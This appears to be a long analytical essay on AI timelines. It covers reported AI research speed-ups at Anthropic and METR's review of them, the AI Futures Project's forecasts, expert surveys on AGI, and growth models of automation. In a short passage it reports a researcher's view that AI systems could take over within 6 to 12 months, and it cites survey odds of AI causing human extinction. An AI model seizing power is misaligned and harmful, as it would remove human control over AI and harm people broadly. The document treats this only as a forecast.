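Tom's Hardware reports two further results from Anthropic. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code, another task with an easily checked result. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody has audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

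Employees' estimates are higher than METR's. In informal polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

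Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already argued that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain was very unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking.

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements well (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa,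 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic's public estimate in August was more cautious than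 its private one, although a company about to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate its progress.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

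### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of its milestones, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI systems do its research alone than the best human researchers without AI. Another, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI would meet the first condition for abundance if it were cheap enough to use. SAR might not, because a system could be excellent at AI research and still be bad at accounting.

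The group lengthened its forecasts after *AI 2027* came out, then began to shorten them in 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. They also forecast an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their median dates for it were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

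By 10 November, all of them expected SAR in 2027. Lifland's forecast had therefore moved more than two years earlier in under three months, even though SAR is a harder milestone than the one he had forecast before. Articles that cite the group's forecasts of 2029 or 2030 are out of date.

#### Extrapolating uplift

The simplest method in the August update extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If this quantity starts at 1, meaning programmers already work twice as fast as they would without AI, and must reach 32 for the Automated Coder to arrive, it needs five doublings. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in September 2028 if each doubling takes five months (25 months in total), or in December 2029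 if each takes eight (40 months).

In the full model, the median required uplift is 32, though Lifland and colleagues thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Using Kokotajlo's median estimates (a target of 20, a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months), the simple method gives May 2028.

These inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. In Anthropic's employee surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time, partly because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend and partly because researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

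The current uplift is also disputed. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If uplift were 1.2, uplift minus 1 would start at 0.2 instead of 1, and would take almost a year longer to reach 32 at the same doubling time.

#### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied on METR's assessment more than on any other source. They estimated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR's numbers imply this figure if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

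Making a company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making its employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs chips for experiments, and an AI assistant does not supply more of them. If progress depended equally on labour and computing power, for example, labour would have to become about 2.9 times as productive (1.7²) to make progress 1.7 times as fast. This could also explain how staff can report enormous personal gains while the company speeds up much less.

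The update uses several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive:

| Method | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research-taste extrapolation | AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported gains in productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The trend in Anthropic's ratings of AI-led work continues | Late 2027 |
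| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point on the capability index adds more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

"Research taste" means skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. It does not assume that automation will speed up progress further. Neither do the methods based on labour uplift and automation levels, so their dates could be too late. The labour-uplift date could also be too early, because it depends on employees' self-reports. For uplift per ECI point, the later date assumes that employees' reports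 are accurate, and the earlier date assumes that there was no meaningful automation a year ago.

The more elaborate filtered model starts from the group's full model, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions, including how automation changes the pace of research. The group kept only the futures that matched its reading of METR's estimate and looked at when SAR arrived in them. The date moves later if the futures must also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because this rules out many of those in which the speed-up was growing fastest.

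Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but here it keeps a small set of simulations from a model that had just made a bad prediction. The forecasters looked for the reason it was wrong and reached no strong conclusion. The remaining simulations could still be a good guide if the only problem was wrong values for some inputs, but the model's February date has little value if the model leaves out something important about how research works.

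The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's assessment of Anthropic or Anthropic's information about itself. An error in those sources would move several dates in the same direction. METR found a smaller acceleration, a factor of 1.4, for all developers. If AI accounted for 80% of that too, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

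Lifland and colleagues nevertheless concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they want one, and Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

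Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Forecasters who follow the field closely had therefore underestimated progress, which is a reason to take the new dates seriously. But those dates could change again, since a single report was enough to move a forecast by two years.

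### Real research tasks

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these forecasts rely too much on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. The research tasks that AI can complete there are much shorter than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's time horizons imply. The gap is also growing, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast implied.

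Naam blames automatic scoring, which favours tidy problems over the messier ones in real work. He credits METR with understanding this and trying to improve its tests, as Kinniment and colleagues did with more open-ended tasks.

Four months at one company is a short period for judging a trend. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, so success rates could stay flat while the models got better. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic is really ahead or the companies are measuring different things.

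Naam and METR could both be right. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks and considered the link to broader ability uncertain. An AI company might double its progress on such tasks while its systems improve slowly at choosing research questions or noticing that an experiment makes no sense. SAR also requires those abilities, so the AI Futures Project's dates depend on how well progress on tests carries over to them. Naam's data suggests that it carries over slowly. Anthropic's automation ratings suggest the opposite. They are based on actual work, but Anthropic's own models produced them. An outside group could help settle the matter by rating a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

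### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

METR found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information. It also saw a significant risk that more capable models would speed up progress further.

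Even without such limits, research could speed up without continuing to accelerate. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note on METR's site. The paper models how AI may speed up AI research and examines whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

The feedback is "strong enough" if each round of progress produces more than the one before. The gains would then keep growing until something else ran out, such as chips or good ideas. Suppose instead that an advance worth one month of progress improves AI enough to produce another half month, which then produces a quarter of a month, and so on. The total approaches two months, so this loop would double the pace of research but not keep increasing it.

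METR's estimate of a doubling is compatible with both cases, so it does not show that the acceleration has become self-sustaining. People still direct most of the research at Anthropic, and AI was not yet making the most important contributions to training on its own. Repeated measurements would be more informative. If the speed-up stayed near twofold for another year while models continued to improve, weak feedback would be the more likely explanation. A rise to threefold or fourfold without a matching increase in computing power would support the AI Futures Project's dates.

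## Surveys of experts and forecasting platforms

Most other forecasters expect AGI later than the AI Futures Project does. Their dates range from the end of 2026 to the end of the century, partly because they answered different questions and partly because many answered before the advances of 2026.

### Published dates for AGI

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, the first in 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and the dates below come from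 its list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled AI researchers in October 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander gives his own odds in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects predicted dates for AGI from company leaders and from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks current AI agents are nowhere near general ability.

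| Who | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| 1,580 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 (50% chance) |
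| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 (50% chance) |
| About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| 103 AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones | 22% say it exists, 24% within two years |
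| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (50% chance) |
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AGI | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | February to August 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By early 2026 | AGI | 2030 (about 50% chance) |
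| Andrej Karpathy | By early 2026 | AGI | About a decade away |

The leaders' dates are approximate. TechBullion also gives 2040 as the 50% date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the survey paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives 2047. Musk had earlier predicted AGI by 2025, and his new deadline is weeks away. Prediction-market traders were more cautious than most of the leaders. In January 2026, those on Kalshi put a 40% chance on OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030, and those on Polymarket put a 9% chance on AGI by 2027.

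The institute's panellists dated AGI on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, so their median dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. The median expert thought AGI before 2100 was 80% likely, so an overall chance of 50% corresponds to a 62.5% chance under the assumption (0.5 / 0.8). Interpolating between the panel's 50% date of 2050 and its 75% date of 2065 puts that at about 2057. The panellists were also predicting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

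Metaculus defines both of its milestones by tests. The weaker one requires a single system to pass a conversation test, do well on two written tests and play an old video game. The stronger one includes a harder conversation test, exams in many subjects, programming problems and the assembly of a complicated model car. Neither involves jobs, so AI could pass both without much effect on the economy. In 2020, Metaculus users expected AGI in about 50 years, and their forecasts have changed a lot since then.

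Definitions can't explain all the differences in the table. AI Impacts sets a harder standard than the institute, because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet its date is eight years earlier. The institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, which may account for some of the gap.

The choice of respondents probably matters within AI research too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Its researchers think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. More replies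 from the companies would therefore probably have made the forecast date earlier. It is less clear that they would have made it more accurate, because company staff know more about unreleased models but also have more to gain from optimism.

In the Cybernews poll, 66% of researchers thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must have held both views, so some evidently expected the breakthrough soon.

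The panels and polls in the table all predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic, and several individuals have since changed their predicted dates. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 unless someone slows development. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

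AGI could arrive early and still not bring abundance. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% a year earlier.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts' survey produced two dates 56 years apart, one for when machines could do every task and one for when they could do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

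*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the date for occupations as also requiring economic deployment. That would explain a long delay, but survey respondents estimated when occupations would become *automatable*, not when employers would automate them. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' researchers are not sure why the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is so large, though they think differences in definition and framing may contribute. One possible reason is that "every task" makes people think of a general ability, while "every occupation" makes them look for the hardest case, such as a surgeon or a priest.

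The same contradiction appeared in earlier rounds. In 2022 the dates were 2059 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, and in 2023 they were 2047 and 2116. Both dates have moved earlier, and the gap has shrunk from 105 years to 69 and then 56. The contradiction suggests that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when they see the question. Because the wording can move these forecasts by half a century, they are weak evidence for any particular year.

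Combining the answers into one date also requires judgement. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by one year and 50% by another. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how these choices affect the results of the surveys up to 2023. Its combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range conveys the researchers' uncertainty better than a single year.

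### How earlier forecasts fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Some of the forecasts he checked, with one from the institute's panel, were:

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
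|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Institute's panel (group medians) | 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
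| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most, so the typical panellist missed by more than he did.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the institute's panel in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict fast progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called his forecast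 "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Progress on many benchmarks is steady on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as two percentage points will expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, not 20%.

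Company leaders do well in Todd's scoring. They were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that their six-month forecasts would take between 6 and 18 months would have done pretty well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives them a worse record. Of five prominent predictions whose deadlines had passed by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger selects high-profile predictions and counts one that comes true late as a miss, whereas Todd's rule allows up to three times the stated period. The leaders' dates can therefore be unreliable even when they are right about the direction of progress.

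Over these 18 months, forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, but they were much more accurate about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and none have appeared.

### What a good short-run record proves

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI 20 or 30 years ahead. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament on world events, where most questions closed within months. That result shows that they weigh evidence well, but not that they can predict when an unprecedented event will happen.

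The misses on benchmarks are also not independent, because one error, expecting the pace of 2024 and 2025 to fade, is enough to explain most of them. A forecaster who avoided that error was right about one thing, which may not help them predict progress on the remaining obstacles to AGI, such as lasting memory or work that can't be checked automatically.

The forecasting record is still a reason to move long-run dates earlier. If the median expert's whole timetable is too slow by a factor of two, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to 12 and AGI arrives in 2038. A factor of four would move that to 2032. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and models got within three points of that after about a year, so the factor on that test was at least four. It was much smaller for the share of work done with AI's help, and the forecasts of output and employment needed no correction.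 The right factor for AGI depends on which of these measures it resembles.

The median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The horizon that METR published in May 2026 is only 1.4 doublings short of eight hours, a gap that would close in under six months at METR's recent doubling rate and in under ten months at its older, slower one. Experts who expected this milestone in 2030 and AGI 20 years later should therefore expect AGI sooner too, unless they think software tasks have little to do with it.

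Experts have so far revised their views slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked the same panellists how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years earlier in 2023 and another five in 2024. Forecasts that use all the evidence should move later as often as they move earlier. Two jumps in the same direction prove little, but together with the missed benchmarks they suggest that researchers have been slow to react.

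### Economic forecasts for three speeds of AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked directly how rich people will be after AGI, rather than only when AGI will arrive. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour to do it carefully. The paper usually reports the company staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

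Respondents first read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, and gave the probability that each would be the best match. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, whether or not anyone was using it.

| Scenario | Examples | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. | 38.6% |
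| Moderate | AI handles nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. | 14.0% |

The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance and the public gave it 18.1%. These figures are probably out of date, because the survey closed before the 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3, the Riemann proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Panellists the institute questioned in February 2026 already thought the rapid scenario was more likely.

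Respondents then made an overall forecast for the US economy, based on everything they believed about AI, and a separate forecast for each of the three scenarios, assuming it came true. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050, overall and under the rapid scenario. Growth is averaged over the five years before 2050. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

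| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

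Even the rapid scenario falls far short of universal abundance in these forecasts. If growth changes steadily between the forecasts for 2030 and 2050, US output in 2050 would be about 2.3 times its 2025 level on the economists' figures and about three times on the AI experts'. The median household would gain only 24% or 18%, respectively, over 27 years. These numbers may not fit together exactly because each median comes from a separate question, and total output also grows with population. But the forecasts still imply that most of the gain would go to people who are already wealthy.

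These changes would be large but not unprecedented. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in 1939. Participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Some of the fall in participation would happen anyway as the population ages. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

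The sample is small and selective. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, and only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Giving more weight to the kinds of economists who seldom replied made little difference to the results, and it could not correct for any difference in opinion between economists who will spend a day on AI forecasts and those who won't.

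### Which policies the respondents support

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. The economists most favoured retraining workers in occupations at high risk of automation, which 72% supported. They expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth and one point to labour force participation by 2030 in the rapid scenario. More generous unemployment insurance had 62% support, and a federal "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI had 56%.

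Economists were less supportive of broad programmes than the public was. Only 14% of them supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, funded by a 15% value-added tax, was supported by 37% of economists and 48% of the public. Economists expected the basic income to leave growth unchanged and lower labour force participation by two percentage points. They thought neither programme was likely to become law in 2026.

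The researchers did not ask respondents to assume rapid progress when saying which policies they supported, so the answers concern a basic income in something like today's economy. One objection to a basic income in such an economy is that people who stop working produce less for everyone else. This objection would be much weaker if machines did most of the work. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable in the rapid scenario, and several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with automation in that scenario.

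### Disagreement about effects, not speed

People who disagree about AI's economic future could be disagreeing about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of spread, of all the forecasts taken together. For an outcome *Y*, such as growth, and a scenario *S*:

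Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] is the average spread that would remain if everyone knew which scenario was coming. Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) is the spread that comes from not knowing it. Each of these divides again into a single forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. For economists, the shares are:

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
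|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Economists' disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for over 50 times as much of the spread in their forecasts of 2030 growth as their disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Both disagreements are small compared with each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range for growth around 2050 was 1% to 7% a year.

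The method has weaknesses. The researchers had full ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario and calculated its spread from the other figures. This gave an impossible result for between 11% and 21% of economists, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. Combining the scenarios also counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. That can't change the 2030 result much, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it would shift about 2% of the total spread.

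Respondents may also have interpreted the same description differently. Karger and colleagues accept that some apparent disagreement about effects could really be about how capable "rapid" AI is. They think this matters little, because people whose written answers departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

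The calculation also depends on how much the respondents think AI progress would raise growth. If nearly all of them think that even rapid progress adds about one percentage point, disagreement about its speed cannot explain much of the spread in their forecasts. Disagreement about speed would matter a great deal in a sample where many people expected 30% growth after AGI. The result is good evidence about what divides these economists, but it does not show that Cunningham was wrong about the wider debate, which includes people with far more extreme views.

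### Whether respondents anchor on past growth

The survey displayed charts of past growth prominently beside the questions. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have happened. The forecasts are consistent with this effect. Past growth had averaged 2.4%, and every group's overall median for 2030 was between 2.4% and 2.5%. Panellists who thought the rapid scenario more likely in February 2026 gave much the same economic forecasts as everyone else.

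Anchoring on historical data explains other answers less well. Respondents saw historical data for the other measures too, yet economists forecast the highest concentration of wealth since the 1930s and a fall in labour's share of output from 55% to 45%. In the rapid scenario, they expected AI to use 15% of US electricity in 2050, up from about 1%. The AI experts saw the same charts and still forecast growth of 5.3%. Anchoring may have lowered the growth forecasts, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 3.5% and the 30% of explosive growth. A survey that showed the charts to a random half of respondents would measure the effect.

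The economists answered that past growth is evidence about future growth. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity, and several noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030, but a weaker one for 2050. In the rapid scenario, AI and robots can do most work as cheaply as people by the end of 2030, which leaves companies almost 20 years to adopt them. Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs. He thinks AI could spread faster, and gives even odds that it will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, growth should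 be much higher in 2050 than in 2030, but the economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. Their 2050 forecast must therefore depend mostly on lasting limits, such as scarce energy or work that still needs people.

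## Growth theory on when automation multiplies output

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected only moderate growth even if AI and robots could do most work by 2030. Some growth models reach infinite output within decades of such a breakthrough, using much the same equations as models that predict moderate growth. The two kinds of model differ mainly in how many tasks people still do, for how long, and how easily cheap tasks can substitute for scarce ones.

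### Output from many tasks

Models of automation describe production as a set of tasks. For a restaurant meal, the tasks are growing the food, delivering it, cooking it, serving it and washing up. Automation means a machine takes over one of these tasks. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ were above 1, a restaurant could make up for having no cook by hiring enough waiters. Every task is essential when σ is below 1, and the scarcest one limits output.

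If *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done, and the weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on add up to 1, output is:

*Y* = (*a*₁*y*₁^*r* + *a*₂*y*₂^*r* + …)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes:

*Y* = 1 / (*a*₁/*y*₁ + *a*₂/*y*₂ + …)

Average speed on a journey follows the same rule. A driver who covers half the distance at 50 km/h and the other half instantly averages 100 km/h, because the slow half still takes as long as before. If AI can do half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, their terms disappear from the formula and output doubles. If it can do 90% of them that way, output rises tenfold.

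Those results assume that everyone doing the remaining tasks carries on as before and nobody joins them. But the people whose tasks AI took over can move to the remaining tasks. If people did all the tasks to begin with and half of those people are now free, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, so output doubles again, to four times its original level. With 90% free, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers and output can reach 100 times its original level.

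*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives both results for any value of σ. When a share *f* of tasks becomes free, output multiplies by (1/(1 − *f*))^(σ/(1 − σ)) if workers stay in their current tasks, and by up to (1/(1 − *f*))^(1/(1 − σ)) if they move to the remaining tasks. The table applies the formulas to σ = 0.5 and 0.3, the latter being the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

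| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

A tenfold rise in output, the benchmark for abundance used earlier, therefore requires 68% automation if σ is 0.5 and workers move freely, but 99.5% if σ is 0.3 and nobody moves. The gains shown for moving workers are upper limits, because they assume unlimited machine output on the automated tasks, which would require many machines, and assume that a laid-off lawyer can rewire a building as well as an electrician can. The true gain would fall between the two columns, probably starting near the one for workers who don't move, since retraining takes years.

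The value of σ matters as much as the share of tasks. Economists have mostly measured how easily firms substitute machines for labour as a whole, and Jones and Tonetti cite estimates between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, which makes substitution between tasks look easier than it is. They also cite the share of US business income paid for computers and related equipment, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

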